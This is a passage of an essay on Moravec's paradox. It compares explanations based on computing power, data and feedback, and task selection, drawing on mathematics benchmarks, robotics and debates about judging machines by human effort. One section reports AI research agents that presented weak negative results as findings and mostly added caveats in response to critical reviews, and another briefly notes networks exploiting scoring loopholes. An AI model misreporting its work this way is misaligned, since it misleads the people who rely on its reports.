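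A rough calculation shows how much more slowly a robot gets feedback than a program that writes proofs. Assume that 1,000 processors each take a minute to write and check one proof. Together they make 1.44 million attempts a day. Now assume that a robot needs two minutes to try turning a key in a lock, and that someone needs another minute to put everything back. Running around the clock, the robot makes 480 attempts a day, so it would take about eight years to make as many attempts as the processors make in one day. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds at first, the processors produce 144 successes a day and the robot produces one every three weeks. A thousand robots would narrow the gap a good deal, but they would also wear out keys, locks and grippers.

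Simulation gives robots some of the data and feedback they otherwise lack. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by simulating thousands of copies at once. Simulators model a rigid leg on hard ground fairly well but are much less accurate for wet sponges and crumpled cloth. This may be why robots became good at acrobatics before they became good with their hands.

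### Mathematics

Mathematics is the best evidence for the importance of feedback, because machines improved so quickly at something people find so hard. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a test from about five years ago, in which OpenAI gave the same school problems to a model and to children aged nine to twelve. The children scored 60 per cent and the model 55 per cent, which delighted the researchers. At the time, many people expected mathematics to be among the last fields AI would transform. Mint attributes the quick progress partly to answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes.

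FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by mathematicians, gives a more exact record. Problems in its hardest level, Tier 4, can take a specialist days. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The record then rose to 31 per cent with GPT-5.2 Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and to 38 per cent with GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

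The last score isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Epoch AI changed the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 in Tier 4, down from 50 at launch. A wrong answer key makes a correct solution count as a failure, so the earlier scores may be too low. Even if the errors had made 42 per cent of the Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the first record would have been only about 9 per cent of the sound problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro's would have been about 66 per cent. The correction may therefore explain part of the rise, but it can't explain most of it.

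Leaked answers are another possible explanation, but GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on FrontierMath are evidence against it. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for scoring before the update, and to their solutions. The model solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. If OpenAI had trained on the answers, one would expect the model to do better on the 28.

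Later tests used problems that nobody had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two problems (3 per cent) with a budget of $300 per problem. On 6 October OpenAI published results from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a results page updated on 29 October, lists many of the 68 as solved in that release. It does not count these solutions towards any model's score because the attempts did not follow the test's protocol.

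OpenAI claimed to have solved 372 of the 4,000, or about 9 per cent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solutions came with code that guarantees their logic, and that mathematicians will probably need years to work through the rest. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, and that none of the three had a Lean proof. He also argues that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. This matters for the feedback explanation because a training system can't use a check that takes an expert six months. Even with a Lean proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

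Some complaints about these results also fit the explanation. In September, 28 Fields Medalists signed an open letter warning that using open problems as a benchmark could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. No program can score understanding the way Lean checks a proof, so we would expect training to improve it less. But the complaint doesn't fit every case. After OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, human researchers adapted the proof technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

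Autor's account also does not fully explain mathematics. He thought formal reasoning was easy to automate because its rules are explicit. The rules for checking a proof are explicit, but mathematicians cannot say how they find proofs, and programs that had only the rules rarely found hard ones. The skill machines gained in these years was largely tacit. Still, it is unclear how much of the rise in scores came from feedback, because AI companies also increased computing power and improved their models in other ways.

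### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that text is too small a source of data. A large language model at the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun assumed that the two optic nerves have a million fibres each and that each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second, for a total of 20 million bytes a second. Over the child's waking hours, that comes to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, more than 50 times the model's training text.

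The obvious objection is that most of these bytes repeat one another. A child who looks at a kitchen wall for a minute receives over a billion bytes and learns very little from most of them. Software often compresses ordinary video a hundredfold or more. Compressed a hundredfold, the child's input would shrink to about 1.15 × 10¹³ bytes, less than the text. LeCun can reply that the retina compresses the image before it reaches the optic nerve, and that repetition helps a learner find regularities. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

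It is also hard to blame the paradox on a shortage of visual data, given how much video is online. YouTube says people upload about 500 hours of video to the site every minute, which comes to 16,000 hours in 32 minutes. Unlike a program watching those videos, a child can reach for a cup, feel it slip and try again. LeCun's comparison is therefore a stronger argument that AI lacks action and touch than that it lacks images. Blind children are also a problem for the comparison, because they learn to talk and reason without any of this visual data.

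For language, by contrast, models get far more data than children. A four-year-old has heard perhaps a few tens of millions of words, and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had over 100,000 times as much. The child still learns to speak, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. What the learner brings to the data must also matter, including whatever evolution has built into the brain.

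### Cognitive dark matter

LeCun was concerned with what people see. A proposal first published in March 2026 and revised in August is about what they think. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, use that name for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. A finished essay, for example, does not show where its writer noticed a mistake and started again. They name six areas where they think such gaps make AI unreliable:

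- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- cognitive flexibility
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

Their main example is a small programming task. They asked three leading models of late 2025 for a web page on which a user could practise three chess positions with a checkmate in one move. The models could write the code for a board with movable pieces, but their most common failure was producing invalid positions. In one session the program had already loaded a chess library that could easily have checked the positions, but the model didn't use it for that and kept repeating its failed approach despite feedback. The simple version of the feedback explanation doesn't easily account for this.

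Mineault and colleagues also use measurements by the AI evaluation group METR to compare how people's and machines' success rates decline as tasks get longer. Suppose a person and two machines each complete half of all tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes. According to the paper's curves, the person would still complete about 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. A machine that failed in the same pattern as current models would complete about 3 per cent, and one that was equally likely to fail at every minute of work would complete less than 0.1 per cent. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do better on long tasks because they notice and correct their errors. Part of the difference could instead arise because a group of people includes some experts who can finish almost anything. They would keep the group's average up on long tasks even if nobody were especially good at recovering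 from mistakes.

The proposal is to fill the gap by training AI on three kinds of data. Cognitive models fitted to people's behaviour could supply estimates of hidden mental states. Eye-tracking and recordings of people thinking aloud would show more of the process, and brain recordings made during complex tasks would measure it more directly. A first milestone would be about 500 hours of well-labelled data. Whether such training would work is an open question, as the paper acknowledges.

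One of the six gaps, cognitive flexibility, has already narrowed without data from human brains. The paper cites the ARC-AGI tests, in which the solver must work out unfamiliar rules, as evidence that models lack this ability. A month after the paper's August revision, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured the same score with software that used OpenAI's memory-management features, but 62.7 per cent with its own standard software. Even the lower figure suggests that models can gain a good deal of this ability without such data.

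### Whether the view can predict anything

The data explanation is easy to apply after the fact. When machines master a skill, one can nearly always find data they learned it from, and when they fail, one can say the right data was missing. "Cognitive dark matter" is especially open to this, because a failure can itself count as evidence that something went unrecorded.

In mathematics, computers could check formal proofs decades before they could find hard ones, so anyone who looked only at feedback would have predicted success far too early. The reinforcement-learning example suggests that this was because a model needs enough skill to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reinforce. Language models got that skill from human text and a great deal of computing. Easy checking can therefore help identify tasks where progress may be fast once it starts, but not predict when it will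 start.

People could make firmer predictions by measuring the causes first. For any task, they could estimate how many hours of recorded examples exist, how much effort it takes to check one attempt, and how often current systems succeed. The view would then predict faster progress on code that has to pass tests than on code that has to be easy to maintain for ten years, and faster progress on proving theorems than on choosing which theorems are worth proving. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) suggest looking at training itself, where updates that concentrate early on a few abilities should predict uneven results later, but they report no experiments.

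Physical Intelligence predicts that a model trained on a wide range of physical tasks will need less and less new data for each additional task. Robotics companies can test this fairly soon. If the hundredth household skill still takes as many hours of demonstration as the tenth, collecting more data will not be enough, and robots will need a better way of learning from the data they have.

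## The view that the paradox comes from which tasks get studied

The explanations from computing power and from data both assume that there is a pattern to explain, which Narayanan doubts. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he says that testing the paradox would mean taking a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting one against the other. He says that when AI researchers tell him the paradox holds, they are thinking only of tasks that people in their field find interesting.

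He sorts tasks into four groups. Some are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or telling how bright a picture is. Programmers routinely solve thousands of these. Others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, picking hit songs or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Serious researchers mostly avoid these because they see no way to make progress.

The remaining two groups get the attention. Researchers like problems such as football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, because people's success proves that the task is possible. Companies invest in tasks such as searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for machines, because this makes their customers more productive. Anyone who looks only at tasks like these will conclude that people and machines have opposite strengths.

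*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same four groups but argues that the paradox arises because people remember the tasks that surprised them and forget the ones that went as expected. If so, a complete list of past AI results would correct the impression. If the paradox instead comes from which tasks researchers choose to attempt, the list itself would be biased, and someone would have to run new tests.

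### How selection can create an inverse relation

Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each group. Score each task +1 if it is hard for people and −1 if it is easy, and score it the same way for machines. Half the tasks are hard for people and half are hard for machines, so both scores average zero and the correlation is the average of their product. The product is +1 for the 200 tasks that are hard for both or easy for both, and −1 for the other 200, so the correlation is (200 − 200)/400 = 0.

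Now suppose researchers discuss only some of these tasks:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Hard for people | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Of the 200 tasks that remain, 100 are hard for people and 100 are hard for machines, so the averages are still zero. But only 20 tasks are now hard for both or easy for both, while 180 are hard for one and easy for the other. The correlation is (20 − 180)/200 = −0.8, a strong inverse relation that is absent from the full set.

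The same selection could even hide a positive relation. Suppose 150 of the 400 tasks are easy for both people and machines, 150 are hard for both, 50 are easy only for people, and 50 are easy only for machines. The true correlation is +0.5. If researchers again keep a tenth of the tasks on which people and machines agree and nine tenths of those on which they differ, they keep 30 and 90, and the correlation in their sample is −0.5. With selection this strong, the sample would show a positive correlation only if the true one were above +0.8.

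This arithmetic shows that selection could produce the whole pattern, but not that it did. Nobody has measured how strongly researchers favor some groups of tasks over others. If they kept 30 tasks from each neglected group and 70 from each of the others, the correlation would be only −0.4.

In at least one study, the choice of tasks determined the sign of the correlation between human and machine difficulty. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, found that the correlation was positive within types of puzzle but negative when they pooled all the types. A comment under the LessWrong post suggests why this might happen. People can easily keep track of three symbols but find thirty very hard, so the human range from easy to hard covers a factor of ten for this kind of task. A computer that handles millions of symbols is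 far above that range, while in object recognition a computer may be far below the human range. Within each kind of task, the harder items could still be harder for both.

### Do researchers ignore what is hard for everyone?

Narayanan's argument holds only if researchers neglect problems that are hard for both people and machines, but they have often worked on such problems. Teams began competing to predict the shapes of proteins in 1994, long before DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted many of them accurately in 2020. RoboCup, a robot football tournament that began in 1997, aims to field a team of robots that can beat the human world champions by 2050, and playing at that level is hard for almost everyone.

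When researchers solve a problem that is hard for both people and machines, it moves to the group that is hard for people and easy for machines. The LessWrong post lists protein folding as hard for both, but it would now be a good example of the second group. Chess changed groups earlier. Many of the successes people cite as evidence for the paradox were once in the group that researchers supposedly ignore. Narayanan could reply that researchers chose these problems because they expected to make progress, which is his point. But then the neglected group contains only the problems that researchers have given up on, which are fewer than all the problems that are hard for both.

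Task selection can explain why people cite chess and walking and never mention tic-tac-toe, but it doesn't explain why vision took so long, because researchers had been studying it since Papert's summer project.

Narayanan's most technical example of tasks that researchers avoid has a different flaw. He says that computer scientists have proved thousands of problems to be "NP-complete", and that this gives strong mathematical reasons to think they will always be hard for AI. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

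Even if they are right, it follows only that no method is fast on every case as the problem grows. Particular cases may be easy. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which the LessWrong post lists as hard for both people and computers. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and deciding whether a trip below a given length exists is NP-complete. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need nearly two years. A method from 1962 stores the best way through each subset of the cities and needs only roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest.

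People can often draw a good route through twenty cities by eye, but they can't show that no shorter one exists. So at this size, the exact problem is hard for people and easy for machines. At sizes where computers can't solve it, people can't either, since the theory gives no reason to think a brain could do it in fewer steps. NP-completeness therefore can't show that a task is especially hard for AI. This hardly weakens the selection argument, which requires only that many tasks be hard for both people and AI. Undeciphered scripts are a good example.

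### What a fair sample would contain

Narayanan says that each of the neglected groups contains an endless number of tasks, which also makes the graph he asks for hard to draw. Nobody can take a random sample from an endless collection without first deciding what counts as one task. Adding two numbers could be one task, or a separate task for every pair of numbers. By splitting tasks finely, a researcher could fill the sample with things that both people and machines find easy and get almost any correlation they liked. A correlation of zero across "all tasks" is therefore no better established than the inverse relation.

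Drawing tasks at random from a fixed list would help test this view. The US Department of Labor maintains such a list, O*NET, which breaks American occupations down into about 19,000 tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) screened out physical work, which excluded 43.9 per cent of the 17,893 tasks with a score. A random draw of 100 tasks would therefore include about 44 that require physical work, enough to represent the physical side of Moravec's comparison.

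But a list of present-day jobs has its own bias, because it leaves out many of the tasks that are easiest for machines. Offices once employed people as "computers" to do sums all day, and those jobs disappeared because machines took them over. The list also leaves out most of what people do without being paid, such as recognising a friend or climbing the stairs.

The broadest test so far covers only part of the list. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models written examples of more than 6,000 O*NET tasks. People with experience of the work judged that a manager would accept 60 per cent of the answers without changes. The models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took a person ten times as long. So among these tasks, difficulty for people, measured by time, only weakly predicted the models' failures.

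This doesn't settle whether Moravec was right, because the study's sample lacks most of the tasks he thought would be hard for machines. Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical work and kept only tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 per cent of the time. Researchers' interests affect which tasks get studied, and so does the need to send a task to a chatbot as text.

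*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) did include physical work. Schaal had three language models rate about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four factors: how much people differ in ability, how much training data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Management, science and engineering came out as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest. This ranking fits the paradox. However, the ratings are predictions, and nobody checked whether a machine could do the tasks. The models that made the ratings were also very probably trained on text about Moravec's paradox.

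### Two replies on behalf of the paradox

Someone who believes in the paradox can accept Narayanan's calculation and still say that it misses the point. Many people expect what is hard for them to be hard for machines, and the paradox may mean only that this expectation is wrong. A correlation of zero is enough to make it wrong. The LessWrong post accepts this much, concluding that a task that is easy for people may be either easy or hard for computers, and that this is valuable to know.

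The reply works for Moravec's own cautious sentence, but it doesn't support the prediction Narayanan most objects to, that scientific research will be automated before folding clothes because people find research harder. Nobody can infer that from a correlation of zero. The reply also holds only if the true correlation is close to zero. If it were +0.5, as in the second example above, someone who assumed that human difficulty carries over to machines would be right three times out of four, so the common expectation would be a decent rule with some memorable exceptions.

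Another reply is that the tasks every healthy child masters are not an arbitrary sample. A paediatrician could list what most two-year-olds can do without knowing anything about AI. The list would include walking, climbing onto a chair, picking up a raisin, recognising relatives and following simple spoken requests. In 1988, machines did badly at nearly everything on it. A rule that covered only these tasks would still be useful, even if it didn't apply to tic-tac-toe or hit songs. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, such tasks share importance for survival rather than simplicity.

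I think this is the better reply, but it protects only half of the comparison.

AI researchers picked the difficult tasks in the comparison, such as chess, checkers and algebra, from everything adults find hard. A university's list of courses would be a fairer sample. The programs of 1988 could solve integrals and prove theorems in logic, but they couldn't write a history essay, interpret a poem or diagnose a patient reliably. So machines failed at most of the adult tasks as well as most of the child's tasks. It is still surprising that they managed some of the adult tasks before almost any of the child's.

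### Closed domains, open domains and two kinds of mistake

Narayanan also finds the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious". He points out that Moravec's evidence that reasoning is easy for machines came from programs like STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs succeed in closed domains, where someone can state all the rules in advance, and fail in open ones. Reasoning about the real world requires common sense, which supporters of the paradox say is hard for machines. If reasoning depends on something hard for machines, it was never easy for them. Narayanan speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

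This criticism applies more to the popular version of the paradox than to Moravec's own. He called reasoning a thin veneer that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it, and he put human-level reasoning last in his timetable for robots. Language models fit poorly with both men's views, because the models learned to reason about many everyday matters without bodies.

Narayanan's own suggestion largely repeats the feedback explanation. Machines lack verifiers in open domains such as law, because nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. In medicine, a machine is also limited by what medical science knows. His account of why reasoning is hard is therefore an alternative to the evolutionary view, but it is compatible with the view that machines lack data and feedback.

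Narayanan blames the paradox for two opposite mistakes. People who think reasoning is easy for machines generalise from chess to science, business and government. They then expect superhuman AI soon, warn of mass white-collar unemployment, or want to fund AI science at the expense of human scientists. People who think robotics is hard take false comfort and assume that physical jobs will be safe for a long time. He warns against this by pointing to computer vision, which people cited as an example of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012.

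The vision example also supports Moravec. Narayanan says that researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, but that the breakthrough was not possible until they had graphics processors. This is very close to Moravec's claim that the field lacked computing power. Although the paradox would not have helped anyone foresee the breakthrough, anyone who used it in 1988 to predict slow progress in vision would have been right for more than twenty years.

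### Superhuman reasoning in 2026

Narayanan's doubt about superhuman reasoning is easiest to test by comparing domains that differ in how easily someone can check an answer. Machines have done very well in mathematics, from the FrontierMath scores to an Anthropic mathematician's still unverified claim, reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. These results count against a blanket claim that superhuman reasoning is a myth, but not against Narayanan's narrower claim about open domains, because machines can often check proofs.

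AI research offers a closer comparison, since it includes both kinds of task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that agents have beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. To test agents on research without a fixed score, they took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

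The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

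The agents obtained dozens of AI reviews during the work. None recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Lack of feedback during the work therefore wasn't the main problem. The feedback explanation could still be right, since it concerns what a model learns in training, but this result suggests that a critic alone won't turn an agent into a good researcher.

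Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had spent months on these questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave a human team the same six days for comparison. Narayanan co-wrote the study and had already taken a public position, although he did not grade the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models.

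The results are more mixed for law, one of Narayanan's examples of an open domain. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family Mertens and colleagues tested, but raters still accepted 49.8 per cent of the answers without changes. The highest rate, 69 per cent, was for the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair work. Machines can evidently do a good deal in open domains, but these results don't show whether they can surpass experts there, because the raters judged whether a manager would accept an answer and didn't assess whether it would win a case.

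OpenAI's researchers hope that the boundary will not last. One of them, Alexander Wei, told Scientific American that mathematics is a good testing ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct. He said the company wants methods that also work outside mathematics. Narayanan allows for this possibility. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends his view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI systems begin to improve themselves.

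### What the three views predict

The views differ on questions researchers could test. The table's entries for the evolutionary view follow Erdil, who expects machines to take over the abstract parts of research before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. The selection argument alone makes few predictions about future abilities, so Narayanan bases his expectations about research on his point about verifiers.

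| | Evolution and computing power | Missing data and feedback | Choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of tasks | Machines do worst at old skills such as seeing and grasping, so an inverse relation appears if the sample contains many of them | Success depends on recorded examples and cheap checks, and human difficulty adds little | Little or no correlation once the sample includes dull and hopeless tasks |
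| Robots with much more data | Some progress, but dexterity still lags unless computing power or algorithms also improve | Large gains, with less new data needed for each further chore | No firm prediction; a breakthrough could come at any time, as it did in vision |
| Open-ended research | Machines master the abstract parts before skilled manual work | Fast progress on code and proofs, slow progress where nobody can judge results quickly | No prediction from selection alone; success in closed domains is a poor guide |

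## Two opposite charges against judging machines by human effort

A person who can solve differential equations can almost certainly count to ten, because people learn the easy skill first and usually need it for the hard one. Making the same inference about a machine is an instance of human-difficulty projection, and it can lead to mistakes in either direction.

People who judge machines by human effort assume that anything able to do a hard task can also do an easy one. If they see a computer win at chess, they may overrate it by concluding that it could also clear a table. The same assumption implies that anything unable to do the easy task can't do the hard one. If they see a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry", they may underrate it by concluding that it is useless at mathematics.

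These two complaints usually come from different critics, but both reject the same statement. A sceptic who thinks winning at chess is no evidence of common sense therefore needs a separate reason to think that a lapse of common sense rules out good mathematics.

### The charge of overrating

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* to explain why AI keeps swinging between optimism and disappointment. She opens with failed forecasts about self-driving cars. In 2016 Business Insider predicted that 10 million would be on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million within a year.

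She blames such forecasts on four fallacies. The second is human-difficulty projection, which she phrases as "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". Like Minsky, she traces it to how little people notice of their own thinking. Herbert Simon once said that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognise your mother. If he was right, researchers could ignore recognition and study only how people reason about what they have already perceived, as most AI research based on explicit rules did.

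Mitchell finds a subtler case in DeepMind's description of Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". She asks for whom Go is challenging, and borrows the counterexample of charades from the psychologist Gary Marcus. Most people can play charades, but it takes acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking.

This mistake reinforces another fallacy she describes, that any impressive result is a first step towards general intelligence. Someone who puts Go near the top of the scale of difficulty would conclude that a program that wins at Go has nearly reached general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

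Using tests written for people can lead to the same error. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), Ibrahim and Cheng list the use of such tests among five human-centred assumptions that shape research on language models. A law exam, for example, leaves out skills that every candidate has, because testing them wouldn't separate good candidates from bad ones. An examiner can assume that a person who passes has those skills, but can't assume the same of a machine.

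Mitchell's charge is most convincing for programs that do a hard task in a way no person could. Deep Blue won by searching through millions of chess positions, a method that would not help it pick up a cup. The charge is weaker for language models, because they learn from text on nearly every subject and the same training often improves many abilities at once.

Her examples are also dated. In 2021 she counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but language models now converse fluently. Anyone who had reversed the fallacy and expected machines to fail at whatever people find easy would have been wrong about conversation.

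Within days of the release of *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed in a forum discussion that Moravec's paradox is important but added that it "also cuts the other way". If chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, he argued, mathematics and physics might be easy too. Another commenter, Bill Benzon, objected in 2022 that chess and Go are finite games with a fixed board, while mathematics and physics have no such limits. AI's progress in mathematics since then supports Ngo's view, at least for problems whose solutions a computer can check.

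### The charge of underrating

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks people often compare machines with an idealized human. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he calls this bias "anthropofabulation," which means defining an ability by the human version of it and exaggerating how well humans perform. He finds it in four common complaints about deep neural networks: that they need too much data, that tiny changes to an image fool them, that nobody can see how they reach a decision, and that they exploit loopholes in their scoring instead of solving the problem.

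One complaint is that AI needs far more data than people do. AlphaGo trained on 160,000 recorded human games and then played over 100 million against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people undercount human experience, for instance by treating a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example of that toy. Human vision takes in ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays memories during sleep and daydreams. Buckner concludes that the ten minutes may be worth tens of thousands of examples.

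This is a good reason not to count the toy as a single example, but the higher number may not be the right one, since most of those views are nearly identical. The reply also hardly helps with Go, because Lee would have had to replay each of his games about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's practice.

Mitchell and Buckner both criticise Simon's remark about 100 milliseconds, but they see opposite effects in it. Mitchell argues that ignoring unconscious processing makes human abilities look easy to reproduce. Buckner, who calls the remark "classic anthropofabulation", argues that ignoring this processing makes people seem to learn from almost nothing, so machines look clumsy by comparison. Both can be right, because someone who doesn't notice how much work goes into recognising a face may expect a machine to manage it quickly and then look down on the machine for needing a million photographs.

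Buckner doesn't claim that neural networks think as people do. He leaves open whether they can combine ideas in new ways, carry a strategy over to a very different task or tell causes from correlations, and he doesn't discuss language. A critic who debated his later book on deep learning argues in *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025) that even GPT-4o struggled with the problems of earlier networks.

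Psychologists who study infants have a more practical way of handling the problem, which is to distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when asked to show it. Chaz Firestone recommends the same approach for AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Performance doesn't always reflect competence. Babies drop their toys without any sign of expecting them to fall. But in a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They do seem to expect things to fall, and they may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

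Firestone wants similar allowances for machines. Image-recognition networks are notorious for labelling visual noise as familiar objects, such as calling a pattern of grey bars and swirls a crossword puzzle. A person would never call it that, but the network has to pick from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "grey bars and swirls". Zhou and Firestone gave people the same pictures and a similarly restricted choice of labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" or "starfish". The people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. They presumably didn't think they were looking at a crossword, and the network's answer may also have been little more than the best available option.

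Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend this argument to language models. They object that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. Critics look for tricks that would explain a model's success without the ability, but few look for obstacles that would explain its failure despite the ability. They call this neglect "auxiliary oversight".

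In one of their cases, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

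Another case shows the effect of computing time. An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who wanted to put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of internal computation, it ranked "jars" above "glow sticks", which makes no sense. After more rounds, without any retraining, it ranked "glow sticks" higher. A researcher who stopped it early would have recorded a failure of common sense that more computing time corrected.

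Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the view that a machine lacks an ability if it doesn't do the task the human way. In their example, a network that memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, but one that learned a general method can, even if no person uses that method. The same reasoning gives a better reason to be unimpressed by Deep Blue. Its method was of no use outside chess, which matters more than its being unlike a human player's.

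People also excuse human mistakes. Native speakers sometimes say "I swimmed", and nobody concludes that they don't know the verb. Millière observes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that critics may discount such slips in people while demanding near-perfect scores from models. A fair comparison would apply the same standard to both.

### Anthropodenial and mechanomorphism

Writers on animal minds have a similar dispute, and people arguing about AI now use some of their vocabulary. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance the idea that animals have humanlike traits, or that people have animal ones. Someone in anthropodenial might watch a chimpanzee comfort the loser of a fight and insist that this can't be consolation.

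This is about how to interpret a behaviour, while human-difficulty projection is about whether the behaviour will occur. A person can correctly predict that a language model will write a moving poem and still deny that anything humanlike went into it. Conversely, someone who expects a chatbot to fail at eight-digit multiplication because people do is treating it too much like a person.

De Waal's argument also depends on kinship between humans and other animals. *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It* quotes him as saying that mammal brains are so similar that scientists study fear in rats to treat human phobias. When related animals behave alike, they probably do so for related reasons. A language model has no kinship with people, and much of its humanlike behaviour comes from imitating their writing, so denying it humanlike traits needs less justification. The charge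 is controversial even for animals. In *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, the journalist Rik Smits complains that de Waal replaces one dogma with another.

Mechanomorphism is the habit of attributing the qualities of a machine to something, traditionally an animal or a person, as when Descartes compared animals to clocks. The word can also describe expecting AI to behave like familiar machines. People who do this trust a chatbot's arithmetic because computers don't make arithmetic mistakes, and doubt that it could write a joke because computers are literal-minded. They judge a task's difficulty by how hard it was for older computers, whereas people who project human difficulty judge it by how hard it is for humans. Someone projecting human difficulty would expect a language model without a calculator to fail at eight-digit multiplication, while someone thinking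 mechanomorphically would expect it to succeed.

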